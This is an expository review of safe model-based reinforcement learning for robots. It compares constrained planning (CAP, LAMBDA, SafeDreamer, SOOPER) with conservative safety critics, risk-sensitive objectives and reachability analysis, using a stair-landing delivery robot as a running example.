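# Conservative critics, risk-sensitive objectives and reachability analysis as alternatives to constrained model-based reinforcement learning

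## What makes reinforcement learning with a learned model unsafe

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. A model-based agent also learns to predict the effects of its actions, and it tests plans against those predictions before acting in the world. This greatly reduces the real experience it needs, but a plan may look safe only because the predictions are wrong. The standard remedy limits a plan's expected harm, which is estimated from the learned predictions. Three other families of methods use learned danger estimates that deliberately err on the high side, objectives that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory that computes the states from which a controller can always avoid failure.

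### One robot and the basic vocabulary

A delivery robot might carry parcels across an office landing, past the open top of a staircase. Its state is its position, heading and speed. Ten times a second it takes an action, which is a command to its motors, and receives a reward, which is a small positive number for progress and a large negative number for a fall. The return is the sum of these rewards over an episode (here, one trip), with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

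A learned critic takes a state and an action and outputs a single number that estimates the future reward, the future cost or the chance of failure. A learned model takes the same inputs and outputs the next state, so a planner has to chain many of its predictions to estimate how a trajectory ends.

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) starts from a basic loop that finds the best policy inside the learned model, runs it in the real world to collect data, and refits the model to everything collected so far. The loop is appealing because it can learn from little real-world data. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, unstable unicycle robot whose learned policy raced substantially better than a conventional predictive controller after 11 minutes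 of real driving.

### How planning exploits model error

Errors in a learned model matter much more when a planner searches over its predictions, because the planner tends to pick plans whose risk the model underestimates. Suppose a robot's planner compares 1,000 routes past a staircase, each with a true 10% chance of a fall. The model's risk estimates are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest estimate will be near 0.3%. The planner picks that route, and the robot still runs a 10% risk of falling. With only ten routes to compare, the lowest estimate would be about 5%. Searching more routes therefore makes the planner underestimate the risk of its chosen route by more, even though the model is no less accurate.

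Real errors are not uniform, which makes the problem worse. Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, point out that optimisation favours actions with high-variance value estimates, since some of those estimates will be high by chance. These actions tend to be out-of-distribution, meaning rare or absent in the data, and they are the ones to avoid in a safety-critical setting. The argument concerns critics trained on recorded data, so dropping the learned model does not by itself remove this effect. For model-based methods, the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that model inaccuracies are particularly harmful inside an optimisation process.

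Researchers call this model exploitation, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it strictly. A model is exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the reverse of their true order. The paper proves that, on any set of policies rich enough to allow small adjustments in every direction, every model is exploitable unless its ranking matches the true ranking exactly or one of the two rankings treats all policies as equal. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies does not prevent exploitability.

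Taken alone, that theorem is less alarming than it sounds. It covers finite sets of states and actions, it counts trivial misrankings alongside fatal ones, and it shows that a bad pair exists, not that a planner will land on it. The more useful result allows a tolerance. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states for any state and action, and let ε be the largest misranking the designer will accept, in units of return. Misrankings above ε are then impossible as long as the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ) steps, does not exceed

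$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With a model error δ of 1% and a tolerance ε of 1, the planning horizon H is 11 steps, or about one second for the delivery robot. Planning 100 steps ahead at the same tolerance would require an error of about 0.01%, so a horizon about ten times longer requires a model roughly a hundred times more accurate.

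Short prediction horizons do seem to protect against model errors in practice. The planning paper *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual returns on one simulated task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each, and found small differences. It credits the short horizon and replanning at every step. But a robot on a stair landing can't always rely on a short horizon, because if it needs two seconds to brake, a one-second plan will not include the fall.

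The location of a model's errors also matters. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) found in experiments that planners exploited model errors near strong non-linear changes in the physics, and that a model's fit to its data was a poor guide to how well a planner would perform with it. The edge of a stair is one of the strongest such changes a wheeled robot can meet, because moving a centimetre further can make it fall.

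### Two kinds of uncertainty

The robot's predictions can be uncertain in two ways. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, and more data would reduce it. The staircase is a danger of this kind. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world that remains however much data the robot collects, such as a wheel that occasionally slips on dust. The survey *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that, in practice, an agent can permanently avoid a fixed obstacle once it has learned where the obstacle is, whereas some actions always carry a risk of backfiring.

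A common design estimates both kinds of uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of neural networks each trained on a resampled version of the same data. Frauenknecht and colleagues explain that each network predicts the next state as a bell curve. The width of the curve represents aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement between the networks represents epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five networks predict how far from the top stair the robot will stop. If all five predict 40 cm, give or take 15, the uncertainty comes from the wheels slipping, which further practice won't change. If they predict 5, 25, 40, 60 and 80 cm, each give or take 2, they disagree because the robot has hardly driven there.

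One defence, used by Frauenknecht and colleagues, is to cut off any simulated trajectory that enters a region where the models in an ensemble disagree by more than a threshold. This relies on disagreement being a fair proxy for error, which nobody can check directly while the true physics is unknown. Networks that learn from overlapping data can agree and still be wrong. In the 2021 experiments, ensembles were not sufficient to prevent exploitation, so the threshold may reduce exploitation but does not guarantee against it.

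The approaches in this field differ mainly in which kind of uncertainty they address:

- Constrained planning, in the version of Ma, Bastani and colleagues, raises the predicted cost of an action where the model is uncertain. That is a response to epistemic uncertainty.
- Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a conservative critic, one with a deliberate bias towards predicting danger. The bias falls on actions that the current policy favours and the stored data seldom contain, so this too is mostly about missing data.
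- Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, address randomness in the outcome itself, such as a driver in the next lane who may yield or may accelerate.
- Reachability, as Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, apply it, treats the unknown part of the physics as a fixed but unknown function of the state and guards against every value within a bound. The bound can also take in outside forces such as gusts.

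Risk-sensitive objectives can address both randomness in the environment and uncertainty about the model. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that risk-sensitive methods had typically dealt with the first, and applies the same kind of objective to the second. A thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), addresses both. But designers have to include model uncertainty deliberately. Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani observe that a learned distribution of returns leaves out the uncertainty that comes from a limited dataset. An agent can therefore weigh its worst predicted outcomes carefully and still drive down a staircase that none of its predictions included.

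### What "safe" can mean

The same word covers at least three requirements, and a policy can meet one while failing another.

Safety as a budget means that the expected total cost of an episode stays below a limit C. Researchers write this as a constrained Markov decision process: maximise expected return subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le C,$$

where c is the cost of a step. Safety in the tail means good results in the worst fraction α of outcomes; the usual measure is the average return over that fraction, the conditional value at risk or CVaR. Safety as avoidance means never entering a forbidden state.

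Suppose a robot can take one of two routes. The stair route has a return of 10, except that one trip in a hundred ends in a fall and a return of −50. The corridor route always has a return of 8. The stair route has the higher average return, 9.4 against 8, and it also satisfies a constraint that allows an average of 0.02 falls per trip. Over the worst 5% of trips, however, its average return is −2, so the corridor is better. Over the worst half, its average is 8.8 and the stair route is better again. A rule that forbids any risk of falling excludes the stair route whatever its return.

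Frauenknecht and colleagues call the expected-cost budget insufficient in many scenarios, and the example shows why, since the budget permits a low but steady rate of falls. Tail objectives, like any objective based on returns, account for a danger only if the reward function penalizes it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces a grid world in which reaching a goal earns 1, everything else earns 0, and entering an error state ends the episode. Every policy there has the same worst-case return, so a worst-case criterion cannot distinguish a careful policy from a reckless one.

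*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety constraint, from limits on expected cost to limits that must hold at every step with probability 1. One of them caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. This is hard to optimise directly, so some researchers cap the expected number of unsafe steps instead, which is never smaller than that probability. The substitute guarantees the original limit but can be much stricter. For example, a robot that gets stuck in a forbidden zone for 20 steps on one trip in a hundred has a 1% chance of a violation per trip, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.2. If the first failure ends the episode, the two quantities are equal. Bharadhwaj and colleagues work in that setting and limit the probability of failure per episode to χ.

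### Violations during training and after it

A violation is an event in which the agent enters a forbidden state or exceeds its cost budget. A policy that commits no violations after training may still have wrecked many robots during it. García and Fernández found that most methods with a changed objective were designed to produce a safe final policy, with little concern for accidents during training. Tang and colleagues' driving agent is an example. It learned over 5,000 simulated episodes, where a collision only lowers the agent's score.

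Safety during training is harder because an agent that can find out a state is bad only by entering it has to enter some bad states. Better algorithms do not remove this problem. García and Fernández conclude that avoiding bad states completely in high-risk environments requires knowledge from outside the agent's own experience. Bharadhwaj and colleagues, whose agent receives only a yes-or-no failure signal, accept that zero failures is impossible in purely online training and aim for a low failure rate.

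This is compatible with the proof by Ma, Bastani and colleagues that, with high probability, every policy during training is safe. Their proof covers small, finite problems and takes the cost function as given. It also defines a violation as a policy's *expected* cost exceeding the budget, so a policy that qualifies as safe can still cause an accident in a particular run.

Fisac and colleagues set a stricter standard by requiring the constraints to hold throughout learning, and their method needs prior knowledge in the form of approximate equations of motion. Their small quadrotor learned to follow a vertical path near the ground without crashing. Recent model-based work also asks for safety during learning, but brings in outside knowledge in other ways. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) assumes a safe, pessimistic policy to start from. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*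 (2026) requires the cost limit to hold in every episode across a sample of the models still plausible given the data, which works only if the set of plausible models is well calibrated.

### Changed objectives and changed exploration

García and Fernández's survey also supplied the classification that much of the literature still uses. One branch changes the objective, using worst-case criteria, risk-sensitive criteria that trade return against risk, constrained criteria, or a few measures borrowed from finance. The other keeps the objective but changes how the agent explores, using either outside knowledge (demonstrations, a teacher who can step in) or a risk measure that guides its actions.

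In a small example from the survey, one policy has an expected return of 311 and another 310, leaving aside a term they share. Their worst-case returns are 44 and 310, so maximizing expected return gives up 266 points in the worst case to gain one point on average. However, a researcher who tested a pure worst-case learner in a simulated cliff world in 2003 found that its extreme pessimism could do more harm than good.

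García and Fernández place constrained planning in the objective branch because adding a constraint transforms the problem, though they admit that it leaves the quantity to be maximised unchanged. Risk-sensitive methods clearly belong there too. Conservative critics fall into both branches, since Bharadhwaj and colleagues constrain the policy's chance of failure and also, at each step, redraw actions that the critic rates as too dangerous. Reachability fits most naturally with exploration guided by outside knowledge. It works like a teacher who imposes an action only when the robot reaches the boundary of the safe set, the region where it can still be saved. In *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2019) add such a layer to a planner that steers by camera images, without changing the planner.

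Choosing one of the three alternatives over constrained planning therefore often means choosing a different kind of system. The original conservative-critic method and Tang and colleagues' risk-sensitive method learn from stored experience of the environment, without a learned dynamics model. Reachability analysis uses a model that engineers write in advance with an allowance for error, and Fisac and colleagues stress that every guarantee depends on that model being valid.

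Some of these alternatives also use a learned model. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a safety filter inside a learned model. The filter replaces a proposed action with the nearest action that avoids both failure and the regions where the model is uncertain. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that this cut failures by two orders of magnitude compared with methods based on constrained Markov decision processes, but that it has no rigorous guarantee.

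## Limiting expected cost inside a learned model

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent seeks the policy π with the highest expected return J(π) among those whose expected total cost J_c(π) is at most the budget C. For the delivery robot, the cost might be 1 for every step on which it hits something and 0 otherwise. How the agent can find this policy depends on whether it knows the transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state.

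### Solving the problem when the transitions are known

Dynamic programming, the usual method for small decision problems, picks the best action in each state separately. A shared budget rules that out, because whether the robot can afford a risk in one state depends on what it spends in the others. Ma and colleagues, in their work on Conservative and Adaptive Penalty (CAP), use the standard alternative, which solves for frequencies instead of actions. Let x(s,a) be the expected number of times in an episode that the agent takes action a in state s, where a visit t steps ahead counts as γ^t. If r and c are the reward and cost of a step, return and cost are weighted sums of x, and the problem becomes a linear program:

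$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,x(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,x(s,a)\le C,$$

$$\sum_a x(s,a)=\mu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}x(s',a')\,T(s\mid s',a')\quad\text{for every } s.$$

Here μ₀ is the distribution of starting states. The second line requires the visits to a state to match the flow into it, from episodes that start there and from moves out of other states. The policy given by the solution chooses each action in a state with probability proportional to its x.

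The best policy is often random. In the earlier example, the stair route has an average return of 9.4 and 0.01 falls per trip, while the corridor has a return of 8 and no falls. If the budget is 0.005 falls per trip, the best policy chooses between the routes at random with equal probability, for an average return of 8.7. This meets the budget exactly, but the robot still runs a 1% risk of falling on half its trips.

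### Putting a price on cost

The linear program needs a variable for every pair of state and action, which is hopeless for a robot that steers by camera. Larger systems mostly use the Lagrangian method, which charges the agent a price λ, called a multiplier, for each unit of cost:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \big[J(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-C)\big].$$

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) explains why this is the same problem. If a policy is within budget, the lowest value comes from λ = 0, which leaves only the return. If it is over budget, λ can grow without limit and push the value to minus infinity. In practice, an algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ, raising it when the policy exceeds the budget and lowering it when the policy is under budget.

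Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of this formulation partly to expected cost having the same form as expected return. With equal discount factors, the two combine into one quantity that any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can maximise.

The penalty per fall, which is the Lagrange multiplier, can be hard to settle. The stair route gains 1.4 units of return for 0.01 falls, so it breaks even at a penalty of 140 per fall. The robot always takes the stairs when the penalty is lower than that and never takes them when it is higher. If the limit is 0.005 falls, a simple learner's penalty will swing around 140, and the robot will exceed the limit about half the time. An augmented Lagrangian, which As and colleagues use, dampens the swings with a term that keeps each new multiplier close to the last one.

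Constrained Policy Optimization limits how far each update can move the policy. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), this method keeps the agent near its cost budget in theory, but practical versions rely on approximations. Without a model, such methods learn the cost of a fall from many real falls, which is the reason to solve the constrained problem in a learned model.

### From simulated cost to true cost

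The agent repeats the basic loop of fitting a model, planning and collecting data, but it plans by solving the constrained problem with its learned model T̂ in place of T. Planning is the weak point because a policy that meets its budget in T̂ may still exceed it in T.

Ma and colleagues bound the shortfall with what they call a cost simulation lemma. Let d(s,a) be the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, and let β be the largest future cost that any policy can run up from any state. Then

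$$J_c(\pi)\ \le\ \hat{\mathbb{E}}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\beta\,d(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],$$

where the hat marks an average over trajectories simulated in the learned model. To see why, follow the policy through the model and, one step at a time, replace the predicted next state with the real one. Each replacement affects at most a share d of the probability, and can raise the future cost by at most β on that share. The discounted sum of these changes is the gap between simulated and true cost.

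The agent does not know d, so it needs an estimate u that is at least as large. It then plans with the inflated cost c + γβu, and any policy that fits the budget at inflated cost also fits it in the real world. For a finite set of states S and actions A, Ma and colleagues prove that the following u is large enough with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}}.$$

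Here n(s,a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Replacing the 4 inside the logarithm with 4K extends the guarantee to every policy in a training run of K episodes.

### Why practice abandons the bound

Take 100 states, 4 actions, 1,000 visits to each pair and δ = 0.05. The formula gives

$$u=\sqrt{\frac{100}{8\times 1000}\,\ln 32{,}000}\approx 0.36.$$

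If a step costs at most 1 and γ is 0.99, the largest possible future cost β is 100. The penalty γβu is then about 36 per step, which adds up to about 3,600 over a discounted episode. A budget limits the true cost only if it is below 100, and the inflated problem has no solution under any such budget.

More data helps slowly, because u shrinks with the square root of n. Bringing the penalty down to 1 per step would take about 1.3 million visits to each of the 400 pairs, which is more than a year and a half of driving at ten actions a second. Even then, the penalties alone would use up a budget of 100. Ending the episode at the first failure does not help, because it cuts both β and the largest possible cost to 1. Covering a whole training run of 30 episodes raises u only from 0.36 to 0.41.

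Ma and colleagues accept that the bound is too conservative to use. They keep its shape and tune its size, with a penalty of κ/√n(s,a) and a scale κ that they adjust after each episode:

$$\kappa\leftarrow\kappa+\alpha\,(J_c-C).$$

In this formula α is a learning rate, not a risk level, and κ never goes below zero. In the small problems, κ starts at 10 and the algorithm halves it until the linear program has a solution.

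The rule for κ resembles the one for the multiplier λ, but raising λ increases the penalty for predicted danger, while raising κ increases the penalty for the model's uncertainty. A higher κ can therefore steer the agent away from unfamiliar states even where the model predicts no danger.

The theorem no longer applies once κ is tuned, because u is then not known to exceed the model's error. A policy can therefore satisfy the inflated constraint and still exceed the real budget. The starting value of κ depends on whether the program has a solution, which doesn't show that the solution is safe, and κ increases only after a real episode has exceeded the budget. The larger experiments estimate expected cost from a single episode, which is a poor way to detect rare accidents. A robot with a 1% chance of falling on each trip will finish about 99 trips in 100 at zero cost, and each of those trips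 lowers κ under any positive budget.

### What CAP achieved

Ma and colleagues first tested CAP in 2021 on 100 random grid worlds of 64 squares, in which a fifth of moves slipped in a random direction. Each training run produced 30 policies, and a policy counted as a violation if its expected cost was above the limit of 0.1. CAP had no violations in any of the 100 worlds, while about 10 of the 30 policies broke the limit without a penalty. The return was almost the same, at 0.494 with CAP and 0.50 without a penalty. Fixed values of κ gave lower returns and between 0.7 and 6 violations.

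The paper presents this as confirmation of its theory, but the result is better evidence for the tuned penalty than for the theory. Each run collected 15,000 steps, or about 59 visits per state-action pair. At that count the theorem's u is about 1.3. Since u bounds a share of probability, which can never exceed 1, a value of 1.3 rules nothing out.

For larger problems, the planner samples hundreds of action sequences and simulates them in the learned model. If enough of them meet the inflated budget, it keeps the highest-reward sequences that do. Otherwise, it keeps those with the lowest cost. It then samples again around the sequences it kept. Much of the later work also uses this procedure, called the constrained cross-entropy method. The method searches heavily over the model's predictions, which is when model errors do the most harm.

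HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot whose cost here is its speed. Car-Racing is a top-down driving game with a cost of 1 for each step on which a wheel skids. The comparison methods learn without a model. PPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to a standard policy-learning algorithm, and FOCOPS corrects each policy update to respect the constraint. A violation is a 1,000-step training episode whose cost exceeds the limit.

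| Task and method | Real steps | Return | Cost | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HalfCheetah, limit 152** | | | | |
| CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 |
| CAP with κ = 0 | 100,000 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 100,000 | 670 | 98 | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,437 | 151 | 108 |
| FOCOPS | 1,000,000 | 1,591 | 160 | 203 |
| **Car-Racing, limit 0** | | | | |
| CAP | 200,000 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |
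| CAP with κ = 0 | 200,000 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 200,000 | −3.2 | 0.3 | 101 |
| FOCOPS | 200,000 | 16.2 | 3.9 | 172 |
| FOCOPS | 1,000,000 | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 |

On HalfCheetah, the penalty clearly reduces violations. Without it, the same planner with the same kind of model broke the speed limit in 80 of 100 episodes. PPO-Lagrangian matched CAP's return only after ten times as many steps and 108 violations. It had no violations by 100,000 steps, but only because it had not yet learned to run fast enough to break the limit.

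CAP's results on Car-Racing are less encouraging, as the car still skidded in nearly half of the 200 training episodes. With a cost limit of zero, the update can only raise κ, so CAP cannot become less conservative during training. Fixing κ at 1 cut the violations to 30, but the return fell to 6.2. PPO-Lagrangian's final cost was low because its policy left the car parked.

The two versions also measure uncertainty differently. For images, CAP uses the disagreement among five networks. For HalfCheetah, it uses the widest bell curve that any of the five networks predicts, which normally measures randomness in the world. With this second measure, networks that are confident but wrong would add almost no penalty.

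### Constrained agents in world models

A world model is a learned model that compresses camera images into a short internal code and predicts how the code will change. LAMBDA (As et al., 2022) trains its policy on trajectories simulated in such a model. It samples five plausible versions of the model instead of adding a penalty. It maximizes the highest return predicted by any version, which encourages exploration, and uses an augmented Lagrangian to keep the highest predicted cost within the budget.

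"Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models" tested LAMBDA on six tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulations in which robots reach goals or push objects past hazards. The budget was 25 units of cost per 1,000-step episode. After 1 to 2 million steps, LAMBDA was the only method within budget on all six tasks. The model-free methods had trained for 10 million steps on most tasks and 100 million on the hardest. However, LAMBDA never learned to push a box to its goal in one task, and its total cost during training was about the same as that of the other methods. The paper left safety during learning as an open question.

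*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger world model and cut the cost budget from 25 to 2. One version plans at every step with the constrained cross-entropy method, and another trains a policy in simulation with a multiplier. With both methods given a budget of 2, the second version earned about the same reward as LAMBDA on five image-based tasks, at 94.3% lower cost.

A budget of zero would not work for planning from images. The learned cost model returns a small positive number even in a perfectly safe state, so the planner would reject every plan. A 15-step plan can also miss hazards further ahead, so some versions of the method add a critic that predicts long-run cost.

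In trained policies, the reward lost to safety constraints varied by task. SafeDreamer's reward in Car-Racing was less than 2% lower than that of the same world model without constraints (763 against 775), and its cost was 0.04 instead of 580. On a simulated Formula One track, its reward was about a fifth lower (25.3 against 32.2), and its cost was 0.4 instead of 56. The September 2026 survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* still uses SafeDreamer as its representative example of constrained training in a world model.

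*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the approach to a much larger policy, a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into commands for a robot arm. Its world model generates video of what the arm would do. For each instruction, the system simulates 16 attempts, scores their progress and risk of collision separately, and combines the scores with a multiplier. In tests with obstacles near the target object, the policy finished its task without a collision 8.25 percentage points more often than the best competitor. With obstacles in positions it had not trained on, it was only competitive with the best model-free method.

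SafeDojo's constraint is looser than the textbook one. The cost of an attempt is the average predicted collision risk over its 16 riskiest steps, and the limit is 0.2. An attempt predicted to collide with certainty at one step, with no risk at any other, would have a cost of about 0.06 and pass. The cost also includes no penalty for errors in the generated video, so it lacks the protection that CAP adds.

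### Staying within budget while learning

The same research group has given two main answers to the question LAMBDA left open. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) allows only policies that stay within budget under the worst model still plausible given the data. Among those, the agent first chooses policies that lead it where the model is most uncertain, so that it learns more and can certify more policies as safe. It pursues reward only later. The paper proves that every episode meets the expected-cost budget with high probability, provided that the agent starts with at least one safe policy, the physics is smooth, and the true physics lies within the model's uncertainty bounds.

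In two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe used Gaussian processes, which are statistical models with well-understood error bars. It incurred no cost during learning, whereas a version without the worst-case rule did, but it ended with a lower reward than less cautious methods. For tasks with camera images, ActSafe used a neural-network ensemble instead, and the agent trained for 200,000 unpenalised steps before the safety test began. It then greatly reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

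In the same experiments, which used the ActSafe protocol, the version of SafeDreamer that trains with a multiplier generally did worse than LAMBDA on both safety and reward. Huang and colleagues had found the reverse. The two studies used different training procedures, and neither ranking seems reliable enough to apply to a new task.

Another approach trains a cautious policy alongside the planner as a fallback. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, object that constrained cross-entropy planning treats the learned model and its cost estimates as exact. Their agent follows a plan only if its critics rate the first action at least as good as the cautious policy's choice on both reward and cost. This avoids a fixed cost threshold, but the comparison still depends on learned estimates, and the cautious policy must also be learned.

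The strongest recent result comes from SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (January 2026), which starts from a policy that is already safe. SOOPER lets a new policy act, but before each action it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost that would follow if the robot took that action and then followed the safe policy. If the total reaches the budget, the safe policy takes over. The estimate uses an inflated cost, the ordinary cost plus a multiple of the model's uncertainty, much as CAP does.

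When the penalty is too large, CAP's planning problem can lose all its solutions, whereas SOOPER switches to the safe policy sooner, so the robot loses reward but stays safe. This difference matters because the multiple in SOOPER's theorem contains γ/(1 − γ), the same factor that made CAP's bound unusable. The factor is 99 when γ is 0.99.

SOOPER also avoids solving a constrained problem during training. In the learned model, a simulated episode ends where the safe policy would take over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the return that policy would earn from there. Training with an ordinary learning algorithm then favors avoiding the handover whenever the agent can do better safely. An extra reward for visiting uncertain states keeps the model improving, so handovers become rarer.

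The experiments compared SOOPER with three other methods on five simulated tasks. All four methods started from the same safe policy, which had been trained under different physics. Only SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning on every task, and its reward was at least as high as that of any other method that stayed within the limit. The team then trained SOOPER directly on a real remote-controlled race car, where it chose actions 60 times a second to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, it roughly doubled the original policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout.

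The proof assumes that the starting policy is safe under every initially plausible model, and that the true system lies within the model's uncertainty. The working version estimates that uncertainty from the disagreement within an ensemble. The researchers found this estimate reliable in their tests, but it isn't guaranteed to include the true system. The budget also limits only the average cost, which they estimated over batches of 128 trajectories in most of the experiments. They describe limiting the probability of entering particular dangerous states as an open problem.

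## Critics that overestimate the chance of failure

Bharadhwaj and colleagues limit the probability of failure in each episode instead of an average cost. Their method, Conservative Safety Critics (CSC), biases a critic's estimates of this probability upwards. It does so by reversing one sign in conservative Q-learning, a technique for learning from recorded data.

### Conservative Q-learning

An ordinary critic, Q(s,a), predicts the return. Training moves this prediction towards a target y = r + γQ(s′,a′), the observed reward plus the critic's own discounted prediction for the next state s′ and an action a′ chosen by the current policy. If the critic overrates an action that never appears in the data for s′, the policy will choose it, the error will enter the target, and no recorded outcome will correct it.

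Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty with weight w to the usual training loss:

$$\min_Q\ w\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

Here D is the recorded data and π the current policy. The first term lowers the value of actions that the policy would choose, the second raises the value of actions in the data, and the squared error keeps predictions close to their targets. In a problem small enough for a table of values, setting the derivative to zero gives

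$$Q(s,a)=y(s,a)-w\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_D(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

where π_D is the frequency of each action in the data. Suppose the policy takes one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, while the data have the opposite proportions. One update lowers the value of the policy's favourite by 8w and raises the value of the other action by 0.89w. The average value under the policy falls by about 7.1w.

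Kumar and colleagues prove that this average is below the policy's true value if w is large enough to outweigh sampling error. The guarantee doesn't cover each action separately, so the critic can still overestimate actions that are common in the data. Leaving out the second term gives a lower bound for every action, but a looser one.

In the 2020 experiments, conservative Q-learning roughly matched the best earlier methods on data from a single policy. It did much better than they did when the agent had to combine pieces of different recorded trajectories. In a medium-sized maze, a simulated four-legged robot scored 61 out of 100 with conservative Q-learning and 0 with every other method tested. Kumar and colleagues also found that, on three tasks, the returns it predicted stayed below the actual returns, while the alternatives, which included taking the lowest prediction of an ensemble,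 tended to overestimate.

### Reversing the sign

For a reward, the cautious error is a prediction that is too low. For a danger, it is one that is too high. CSC's critic Q_C(s,a) predicts the chance of a later failure, with distant failures discounted, and learns from a signal c that is 1 at a failure and 0 otherwise. The loss is

$$\min_{Q_C}\ w\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q_C(s,a)-c-\gamma Q_C(s',a'))^2\big].$$

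The first term now raises the predicted danger of actions the current policy would take, and the second lowers it for actions the agent has already taken. If the delivery robot has mostly driven slowly near the staircase and its new policy would drive fast, the critic's estimate of the danger of driving fast rises before the robot has tried it.

The size of the shift depends on how unfamiliar an action is, not on how dangerous it is. With the 90% and 10% proportions above and w = 0.5, the weight used in the experiments, the estimated chance of failure would rise by 4 for fast driving, even though the maximum is 1. It would fall by 0.44 for slow driving, so the critic would understate the danger of the familiar action. Shifts should be smaller in practice, because the agent keeps adding data from its current policy and each update changes that policy only slightly.

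The policy update uses advantages. The advantage of an action is its predicted reward, or danger, minus the policy's average in the same state. The agent maximises the average reward advantage subject to two constraints:

$$\hat V_C+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A_C(s,a)\big]\le\chi,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}})\big]\le\delta.$$

V̂_C is the failure rate in the latest batch of episodes, Â_C is the danger advantage from the biased critic, and χ is the failure limit. The KL divergence measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones, and in this section δ is the limit on that distance. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the failure limit. To enforce δ, the algorithm shortens the step until the new policy is close enough to the old one, and discards the update if 20 attempts fail. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement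 Learning* (2023) lists the computation these updates require, which CSC inherits from Constrained Policy Optimization, as one of CSC's drawbacks.

### Redrawing dangerous actions

CSC also checks each action before the agent takes it. The agent draws an action from its policy and accepts it only if the predicted danger is at most

$$\varepsilon=(1-\gamma)(\chi-\hat V_C).$$

The term in brackets is the unused part of the failure allowance, and the factor 1 − γ spreads it over an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. With χ = 0.03, γ = 0.99 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so the agent redraws any action with a predicted danger above 0.02%.

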